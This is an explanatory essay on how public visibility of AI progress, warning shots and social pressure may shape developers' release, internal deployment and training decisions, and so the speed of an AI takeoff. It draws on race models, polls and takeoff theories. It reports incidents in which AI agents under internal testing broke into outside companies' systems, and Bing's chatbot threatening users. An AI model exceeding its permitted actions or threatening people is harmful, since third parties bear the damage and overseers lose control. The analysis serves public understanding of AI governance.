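# Public visibility of AI capabilities and social pressure on how AI is deployed

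## What the public can see of AI, and how pressure reaches developers

AI companies do some of their work in public view, and people who see it sometimes press them to act differently. In March 2026, OpenAI put a planned erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely. Staff and investors had objected to it, according to a Financial Times report that AFP relayed.

Cases like this raise two questions. One is whether outside pressure changes how developers release and use their systems. The other is whether it can change the speed or course of a *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. For visibility to do that, six things have to happen in order:

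1. A capability exists: some AI system can do something new.
2. People outside the developer see it. A capability they can use, watch or read about is a *visible capability*.
3. Opinion changes, or *salience* does. Salience is the weight people give an issue against others, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter may distrust AI for years before she lets it decide her vote.
4. Someone imposes a cost on the developer, or offers a reward. Costs and rewards of this kind, short of binding law, are *social pressure*.
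5. The developer changes a decision.
6. The changed decision alters the takeoff.

Any link can fail. A company may keep its best system to itself. People may see a capability and not care, or worry about it and keep paying for it. The developer may decide that a delay would hurt it more than an outcry. Or it may make a real change that doesn't affect the pace of research, as is surely true of the erotic chatbot. If each of the five steps between links independently had a 70% chance of holding (an invented figure), the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time. Real links are neither independent nor all-or-nothing, but the calculation illustrates why good evidence for one link, such as a poll, settles so little about the rest.

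Public visibility can also push developers to move faster. A demonstration that frightens a voter may persuade an investor to fund a rival developer, and investors need to have heard of a capability before they put large sums behind it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

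### Four ways of seeing a capability

Most people know AI through products, which add other layers of software around a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an interface can conceal layers such as content filters, which skew a user's idea of how well the model performs. To the user, a refusal looks much like an inability. Publishing the model itself only partly solves this, because few people can run a large model on their own machines. The paper estimates that the processors alone for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, cost $200,000 or more.

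Company staff often see AI systems that the public does not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Internal systems may also read the developer's private code or start training runs on its machines, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

A demonstration shows an AI system doing a task that someone chose. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that researchers built to automate a whole research project, from the first idea through the experiments to the written paper. Reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted the resulting paper. People who hear of the acceptance learn that this is possible, but not how often the pipeline fails, what a success costs,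 or how much people helped. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also warn that good scores on the field's standard tests (benchmarks) may not turn into productivity at work.

Announcements can reveal more about a company's internal systems, since a developer can describe a system that nobody outside has used, but they are also the hardest to check. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper cited his statement that about 90% of the company's internal code was AI-generated. Yet Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of "over 80%" of approved code for May 2026. The figures may well measure different things, code written and code approved, but outsiders have little information with which to reconcile them. Kwon and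 Casper complain more generally that information about internal systems becomes public only when the company chooses.

Companies have only partial control over what an incident reveals to the public. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents internally for hacking skill, so the public learned about them through harm to a third party. Writers on AI use the term *warning shot* for a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that might persuade people to act.

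The public can learn of AI incidents late. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and according to KTVU, the disclosure followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic found three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and declined to name the victims. It is also not always clear whose AI was responsible. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce saw a resemblance to earlier OpenAI agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. From an incident alone, the public usually can't tell how many runs went well or how many similar failures nobody noticed.

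### The channels of pressure

Customers can cancel subscriptions or contracts. Investors can ask awkward questions or sell their shares. Staff can object, leak or resign, and recruits can turn down offers. A senior executive reportedly left OpenAI in protest at its partnership with the Pentagon, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

Investors can also buy shares, so their pressure can in principle reward a company as often as it punishes one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pause in November 2026. One day's trading is weak evidence that shareholders wanted caution, but it counts against the assumption that markets always punish delay. Nolan also describes mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community, formerly its close ally. These critics have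 little money to withhold, but they can damage the reputation that the company uses to attract staff and customers.

The press applies pressure mostly by informing everyone else, although in Google's case a reporter's question may have been enough to bring out the facts. Politicians can hold hearings, summon executives and threaten legislation.

Laws already in force are separate from social pressure, because companies must obey them whatever the public thinks. Kwon and Casper's survey includes the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents within 15 days and to summarise the risks of internal use each quarter. Bills that have not passed fall under social pressure, as do voluntary promises, such as the commitment to police their own models that Anthropic and other companies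 signed with President Trump.

Lawsuits put both legal and social pressure on developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. Courts will decide these suits under existing law, but investors who fear bad publicity apply pressure long before any judgment.

### Four decisions that pressure may touch

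The mildest result of pressure is a decision about how a product behaves, including what it refuses, whom it serves and what it warns about. AFP reports that OpenAI introduced an age-verification system after families of teenagers sued it.

Developers also decide when to release a model, and to whom. *External release* means making it available to people outside the company, whether everyone or chosen customers. A *staged release* does this in steps, by model size, features or group of users, with time to watch the effects. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems.

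A developer also decides how to use a model internally. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model solely within the organisation that developed it, including for research on the next model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, quote the International AI Safety Report's statement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first. AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in these companies, so a company that automates it gains a lead that helps it get further ahead. Some systems might then only ever be used internally.

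A company that postpones a release after an outcry can go on using the model in its own laboratory, where it develops the next one. Stix and colleagues think companies may cut back external releases anyway, to protect their advantages over competitors. Public objection and commercial interest would then both push towards fewer releases, and the public would see less of what AI can do.

The decision that bears most directly on a takeoff is whether and when to train the next model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models, moving early training of its next one from November to January, and setting a 14-day wait before newly trained models could help with research on their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

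### Takeoff, fast and slow

The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person across most mental work, to superintelligence. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* credits this definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and objects that both terms are vague. According to AI Impacts' summary, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Usage has changed since then. In the fast view that Planned Obsolescence describes, vastly superhuman AI arrives within months of the full automation of AI research. In the slow view, the transformation takes years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

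Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested a test for takeoff speed that avoids the word "superintelligence". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If output starts at 100, climbs to 200 over four years (about 19% a year), and reaches 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow. If it instead grows 3% a year to about 113 over four years and then jumps to 226 in the fifth, the takeoff is fast.

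*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI can progress gradually and still barely register in the economy until late. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 while AI contributes 8 and grows fivefold every year. Total output is then 108, 140 and 300 in successive years. It grows by about 40% over the four years ending at 140, then more than doubles in the next year. Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff, even though AI's own growth rate hasn't changed. Anyone who relied on economic statistics would have had almost no warning.

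Gradual progress can still be fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

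The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. I. J. Good described the loop in 1965 and named its result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from loops where people still do nearly all the work to loops where machines do all of it, including those whose gains soon fizzle out.

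Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI research were fully automated. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, but better AI also enlarges the automated workforce that looks for them. Estimates from past AI progress suggest that the growth in the workforce would outweigh the growing difficulty. If it did, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The absence of other bottlenecks is a big assumption, because experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more.

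Progress this fast would also change what outsiders see. A developer that released a model every three months at ten times today's pace would put two and a half years of present-day progress into each release. Ord argues that such jumps would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of intermediate systems. Chan and colleagues add that substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders seeing any of it. Planned Obsolescence describes a fast view, in which software improves rapidly while physical technology hardly changes, and a slow view, in which AI must first automate the physical work of making its own hardware, which people can watch. Outsiders are therefore likely to see the least in a fast takeoff, when there is also the least time to make up for it.

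Ord puts particular weight on how long each pass through the loop takes. Anthropic's 14-day wait adds directly to that time. It would lengthen a three-month loop by about 15% and double the length of one that had shrunk to two weeks.

### What would have happened anyway

Showing that an outcry made a company reverse course requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the pressure, the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but observers still tend to credit the outcry when a reversal follows one.

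OpenAI may have had several other reasons for shelving the erotic chatbot. It told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before it decided. In an earlier statement quoted by Tom's Guide, a spokesperson said the company preferred to work on things that were a higher priority for more users. The Next Web reports that engineers had trouble producing explicit material without illegal content, and that the system for estimating users' ages got roughly one in ten wrong. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* ties the decision to a shift towards business products.

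The effect of the age checks is hard to separate from the effect of people's objections, even hypothetically. An error rate of 10% stops a launch only if the company expects people to object, and lawsuits and a federal inquiry had given OpenAI reason to expect that. If the age checks alone would have held the feature back until September 2026, the objections of staff and investors could have made a difference only after the first six months. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in early September.

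Anthropic's delay has the same ambiguity. Amodei called it a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it. But the delay also came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, amid AI break-ins and complaints from old allies. Companies have an interest in presenting a retreat as prudence, so their stated reasons are weak evidence on their own. Counting public reversals can also understate the effect of pressure, because a developer that foresees an outcry may drop a plan before anyone outside hears of it. Dated internal records would help show whether pressure caused a change, as would a comparison with a rival that had the same technical trouble but less public attention.

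## Arguments and models of how developers respond to visible progress

Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, much of the debate about pressure has run on argument. The hopeful version has four premises:

1. A slow takeoff shows itself. People meet many intermediate systems along the way.
2. People recognise what they see. They treat those systems as evidence of what later ones could do.
3. They demand caution, and attach a cost to ignoring them.
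4. Developers yield, and they yield on the decisions that govern how fast AI improves.

If all four are true, a slow takeoff partly slows itself, because faster AI progress draws more objections, which lead developers to take more care.

OpenAI published the best-known corporate version of the argument in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would release successively more capable systems so that the world could adjust gradually. Ordinary people and governments would have time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and write rules for it. The company would learn from each release and avoid having only one chance to get things right. Altman also preferred a takeoff that started soon and went slowly, because a longer wait would leave more computer chips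 that a sudden advance could use at once.

Altman's argument assumes less than the four premises do. He wanted society to adapt to AI, which it could do without ever delaying a release. He allowed that the balance of risks might shift and that OpenAI would then change its plans, but he left the company to judge when that had happened. The philosophy also suited a company that earns money by releasing products. It is useful as history mainly because it commits OpenAI to a claim about visibility: people who use a series of gradually improving systems will be better prepared for the last of them than people who first hear of AI when it is already very powerful. That claim depends on the public seeing systems close to the best in existence and drawing the right lesson from them.

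### Would anyone recognise the signs?

More than five years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued against the idea that people would recognise the signs. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

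Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish held the students back more than doubt about the fire did. Each kept a calm face while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

He argues that AI will never produce an equivalent. Whatever a machine achieves short of AGI, a sceptic can reply that the task was easier than people had supposed, and the sceptic will often be right. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a good deal about chess but little about how close general intelligence was.

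Yudkowsky also doesn't expect experts to settle the matter. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one three years later. Two cases chosen for their irony don't establish how often experts miss what is coming, but the mechanism behind them is more persuasive. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed project knows, while nearly everyone else judges how far off it is from what they know themselves. This gap in knowledge also weakens the premise that a slow takeoff would be visible, because progress can be gradual inside a laboratory and reach everyone else in jumps.

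Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence about the distant future was not based on a worked-out model of progress. The episode also suggests that surprises in AI persuade so few people because those who never said what AI could not do have no failed prediction to explain.

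Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied four years later in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace 2021). She accepts that fear of embarrassment makes groups react too little, but doubts that alarms cure this or that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm rang as well. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where customers had been oddly reluctant to leave. The usual explanation is that they were waiting to pay, but Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports it.

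In her account, concern ratchets up as evidence builds and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, making it easier for others to follow. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. The world became cautious about the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, climate change and nuclear weapons without any single moment when worrying about them became respectable.

The years since 2017 fit Grace's account fairly well. In 2026, Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote publicly about what might follow if AI research automated itself. People who discussed this had once been seen as cranks, and no single event had made it acceptable. But Yudkowsky wrote that the signs might become blatant enough to overcome the embarrassment "very soon before the end". He would expect open discussion of an intelligence explosion if the end were close, so such discussion doesn't favor either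 account. He was also right that no single advance would end the disagreement.

The larger problem for Grace's ratchet is speed. If AI progress were ten times faster, a pace that Chan and colleagues consider, and the public took two years to become alarmed, people would be reacting to systems that were behind the latest ones by about twenty years of progress at today's rate. Concern about climate change has had decades to build. Grace says that the ordinary process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. Her reply is enough to defend the hopeful argument if a takeoff takes years, but it helps much less if a takeoff takes months.

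### Whether a warning shot would work

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks many people misunderstand warning shots when they expect a visible failure to cause the alarm that gradual progress may not. In a passage that a reader reproduced under Elmore's *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), he calls a warning shot a conclusion, not a fact or an observation. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so one observer sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug that engineers patched in an afternoon.

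Gwern had in mind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because the chatbot plainly couldn't carry them out, and then got used to them. He expects the same of other early failures. A system too weak to do real damage will usually look incompetent while it tries. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to treating any particular failure as one.

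Gwern is right that every incident needs interpreting, but interpretations sometimes converge, most reliably when someone has the job of producing them. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that American aviation regulators investigate every crash in exhaustive detail. Airlines and manufacturers therefore don't have to argue from scratch about whether a crash meant anything. AI developers, according to the site, mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Outsiders then have little to go on except the developer's assurance.

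Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, describes how even a lethal AI failure might change nothing. In her scenario, an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment decides to let several thousand patients die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers offer other explanations on behalf of their clients. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still paying attention don't believe it.

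Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already hold a worldview that the event would confirm, quickly see that it does, and know what to do next. Her example of this working is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough linguistics to have firm ideas about what a computer could not do with language. When ChatGPT did it, she left her job in another field and, some months later, founded PauseAI US.

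But many people who understood ChatGPT equally well started AI companies or invested in them. Prior understanding made the event meaningful to both groups, but what they did about it depended on their other beliefs and interests. Elmore's theory also implies that campaigners such as herself are indispensable, which is a reason to want better evidence than her own history. Political scientists have some evidence on such events, which they usually call "focusing events", as a commenter on her essay points out. Thomas Birkland studied how disasters such as hurricanes and oil spills change political agendas, and found that much of their effect depends on whether organised groups are there to make use of them.

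If Anyone Builds It argues that people may draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. An AI system that people can stop after it has done some harm must be fairly weak, so the harm may not turn anyone against much stronger systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers could say a cleverer model would have seen through the trick. Covid-19 is a partial precedent. Experts still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Even the possibility could have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet as of August 2025 such research remained largely unrestricted worldwide.

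The attacks of 11 September 2001 had the opposite result, provoking a huge response against a country that had little to do with them. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opening. The site concludes that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had already prepared for a ban. On this view, the nature of the event matters less than Gwern or Elmore suppose, and anyone with a plan ready can use it, including people who plan to build faster.

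During 2026 some campaigners for a halt came to think that the public was paying too little attention, and that nobody had to be harmed to change this. In their view, most people already distrust AI companies and would object strongly if they followed what the companies were doing. Open letters or incidents that physically hurt nobody, such as the Hugging Face break-in, might be enough. The campaigners also think AI differs from the hazards that governments usually ignore until people die. A politician could remain in office after a disaster like Chernobyl, but a single AI catastrophe might kill him along with everyone else, so he has a selfish reason to act in advance. They note that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

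The public attention an incident gets doesn't always match its technical seriousness. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the region and the security profession remember it. The criminals who attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021 never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. An AI failure that closed a bank's payment system for a day might change American opinion more than a much more ominous laboratory result.

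The nuclear comparison supports the campaigners' case less than they suppose. Before anyone had detonated an atomic bomb, the governments that grasped its power set out to build one. Some of the physicists who raised the alarm in America did so because they feared that Germany would get there first. A government that comes to see AI as a source of overwhelming power may likewise see a foreign rival, rather than AI itself, as the main danger. People who see an advance clearly and believe it matters more than anything else in politics may therefore press developers to hurry.

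### What developers learn about each other

Developers can also use publicly available AI systems and public benchmark scores to judge how far they are ahead of or behind their competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which this knowledge is usually harmful.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and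 at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, its closest rival has two options:

- It can cut its own precautions enough to overtake. It has to make up the gap D, so its safety falls to just under s − D, and that is also roughly its expected payoff.
- It can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability s, which gives the rival an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.

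The rival does better by overtaking when s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety level s only to D/e without being overtaken. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.6, the limit is 0.5, where the rival's payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or accepts defeat. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the rival would overtake, because it would get 0.5 by doing so and only 0.32 by accepting defeat. A leader at 0.5 wins the race and then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

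A larger lead makes the winner safer, and greater enmity makes it less safe. The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compare the race just described with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even its own. How the three compare depends on how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, which they represent by the range of possible capabilities. The following probabilities of disaster come from putting two sets of values into their formulas, with two teams in each case.

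| What teams know | Skill matters a lot (range 2), enmity 1 | Skill matters little (range 0.5), enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both columns, as it is throughout the model. A team that doesn't know its own position can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would win the race, so it gains little on average by making one. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut precautions, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team cuts precautions whenever another is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. Full knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than teams knowing only their own capability. The second column shows an exception noted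 in the paper, where skill counts for little and enmity is moderate.

The 2013 paper described AI researchers as effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI was. Today's frontier developers can learn where they stand from benchmarks, each other's products and the staff who regularly move between companies. They are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top one, and no policy on releases is likely to return them to ignorance. The practical question is whether slightly more visibility helps. The model has a large gap here because it leaves out the public, so nobody in it can punish a team for cutting corners.

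A simple extension, which is not in the paper, fills this gap. Suppose that customers, staff and investors impose a penalty, P, on any team that cuts its precautions to overtake. The rival's payoff from overtaking falls to s − D − P, and the leader can choose a safety level up to (D + P)/e without losing its lead. Social pressure on the rival therefore has the same effect as a longer lead. With the earlier numbers, a penalty of 0.12 raises the limit on safety from 0.5 to 0.7.

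Pressure that falls only on the leader can instead reduce its precautions. If the leading company loses staff or money because of an outcry and its lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, the level of precaution it can maintain drops from 0.5 to 0.33. This is a reason to worry about campaigns that target the most famous developer and spare its competitors. The concern depends on the model's assumption of a fierce race with one prize and a single moment of victory. A company that expects to sell AI for many years, alongside several others, has more reason to protect its reputation and less reason to risk everything to finish first.

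The penalty also requires outsiders to see the precautions. Products and benchmarks mostly reveal capability, while a company's tests, its security and its response to bad test results are much harder to observe. If the public learns only how capable each system is, rivals get all the information that makes the race dangerous without the public getting much of what it would need to punish carelessness.

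### A simple rule for releases

The race model treats safety as one quantity, chosen once, whereas a company also has to decide whether to release each particular product. To illustrate that decision, let g be what the company gains by releasing now and being first, p the chance that the product causes harm that becomes public, and L the company's loss if it does, from sources such as lost customers, lawsuits and departing staff. A company that cares only about money releases now if g is greater than p times L.

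Suppose a company would gain $200 million by releasing a product, with a 10% chance of public harm that would lose it $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company releases. If the press watches more closely and customers become less forgiving, the probability of harm, p, and the loss, L, might both double. The expected loss would then be 20% of $2 billion, or $400 million, and the company would hold the product back. If only one of them doubled, the expected loss would be $200 million and the company would be indifferent. Modest changes in public mood can therefore reverse a close decision, but a company that stood to gain $5 billion would release in all these cases.

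The rule is too simple because delay doesn't remove the risk. The benefit of waiting depends on how much safer the product becomes in that time. If three months of testing would reduce the chance of public harm from 20% to 15%, with $2 billion at stake, the delay would save an expected $100 million but cost $200 million in lost advantage, so the company would release at once despite the outcry. Pressure delays a product most effectively when there is something specific to fix, because a general dislike of AI may damage a company just as much if it releases three months later.

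p is the chance that harm becomes public, which is lower than the chance that harm occurs. A company can reduce p by making the product safer or by making failures harder to discover, and social pressure rewards both. Legal duties to report incidents make concealment riskier, even where the penalties are small, so prevention becomes the more attractive way to reduce p.

The problem is clearest with internal use. When a developer keeps a model inside the company, the model can't hurt customers and they can't post screenshots of it, so p is close to zero. If p is one in a thousand and $2 billion is at stake, the expected loss is $2 million, and the company will go ahead with any internal use worth more than that. Speeding up its own research is probably worth far more. An outcry that stops the release therefore has little effect on internal use, and may even free engineers to work on the next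 model. If developers now expect more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, the internal p has risen, though a company could respond by isolating its test systems better and using them as much as before.

### Campaigners who choose their targets

The release rule takes p and L as given. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, developed a theory about the people who try to change them. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), he used the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct without going through government. An activist makes a demand and can threaten a campaign, such as a boycott. The activist's power comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. The company weighs the cost of giving in against the damage it expects from a campaign. In later work with Daniel Diermeier, Baron added a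 reward that the activist promises if the company complies, such as an endorsement or an end to the criticism.

Because companies and activists anticipate each other's moves, a campaign can affect companies it doesn't target. A company that expects to be an attractive target may change its conduct early so that the activist targets another company. Another may fight a demand it could have met cheaply, to deter other activists from making demands. Activists do best to choose companies that are likely to concede. In AI, that would tend to mean a well-known company with millions of subscribers, even if a competitor that sells only to governments or other businesses behaved worse. In Baron's analysis, a demand that raises one company's costs also helps its rivals, unless customers prefer the company that conceded and will pay more for its products.

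Baron's theory assumes that the activist can state her demand and tell whether it has been met. This holds well for a demand such as "don't launch an erotic chatbot", since anybody with an account can check. If she demands that a company wait before it uses a new model in research, she has to rely on the company's word, leaks or an inspector. She can't credibly promise to end a campaign in return for a concession she can't observe, so the company gains little by making it. Private politics should therefore be strongest over features and launches, and weakest over the internal work that matters most for a takeoff.

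### A developer that already cares

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a developer that needs no pressure because it counts the welfare of people outside the company as part of its own payoff. The developer has an AI model that can find flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. The developer moves first and can release the model to everyone at the same time, give it to defenders before attackers get it, or withhold it from both throughout.

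After the developer has chosen, a defender and an attacker race in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for users to install it everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program to exploit it, but can also work backwards from a repair the defender has shipped. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and better AI raises that chance. A step with a 25% chance each week takes four weeks on average.

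Attackers have a shorter path than defenders, and equal access to better AI doesn't remove that advantage. At the rates Landolt and colleagues assign to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to find and exploit a flaw, while a defender needs about ten to find a flaw and ship the repair. An attacker with only Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks, so early access to the new model puts the defender ahead. In their main calculation, the best policy is to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate release to everyone.

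The 24-week figure is much less certain than the direction of the result. No one has measured the weekly success rates. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five imaginary security experts, who estimated the rates from benchmark results. The researchers also had no data on what a week's delay costs a developer, so they picked a value from the range in which the decision isn't obvious. Early access for defenders was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials when the researchers varied the success rates at random.

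Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model. The calculation provides a good reason for such a programme, but we can't infer from it that Anthropic acted for that reason, since early access also pleases important customers, attracts publicity and reassures politicians.

The assumption that matters most for the effect of social pressure is that the developer's payoff equals the defender's welfare, counted in full, minus the cost of delay. In the main calculation, the 24-week window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and costs the developer 1.2. A developer that gave the defender's welfare less than about a third of its full weight would do better to release immediately than to wait 24 weeks, although it might still accept a shorter wait. One that gave it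 no weight would not wait at all. Social pressure could raise this weight by making a developer that is indifferent to other people's losses act as though it shared them. Landolt and colleagues say that a developer's private costs may lead it to choose a shorter window than society would want, and they leave the remedy to later work.

The model also leaves out competing developers. In it, attackers stay a generation behind for as long as the one developer waits. If a competitor released an equally capable model to everyone in the fourth week, attackers could use that model, and the remaining twenty weeks of delay would cost the first developer money without protecting anyone.

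## Polls and survey experiments on AI

The hopeful argument holds only if people grow more worried as AI improves and then make demands that a developer can't refuse without losing money or facing trouble. Pollsters have measured the worry for five years, but what people would do about it is harder to measure, and some of the most quoted results are weaker evidence of pressure than they seem.

### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

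In the second half of September 2026, three national polls found most Americans uneasy about the speed of AI. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News headlined its report, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), with the finding that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days ending 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% called a slowdown in AI development a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Thirty-nine percent called AI's effect on society negative, and 11% called it positive.

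The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, ran a poll from 24 to 28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast".

The 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was up from 36% in August and was the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. The rise may be a response to the summer's incidents, but it could also be sampling error, which could shift the difference between the two polls by nearly four points if the August sample was about the same size. The majorities for going slower are far too large to be sampling error.

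Respondents can support a slowdown in a poll without giving anything up. Reuters and Ipsos came closest to testing a trade-off when they asked people to choose between two goals for the United States. Developing AI safely and responsibly was more important to 73%, while staying ahead of the rest of the world was more important to 23%. However, few people will readily reject an option worded "safely and responsibly". In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was moving too fast, and most rated economic growth as a highly important aim for government policy on AI. At least some people must therefore hold both views, but the poll doesn't show which they would give up.

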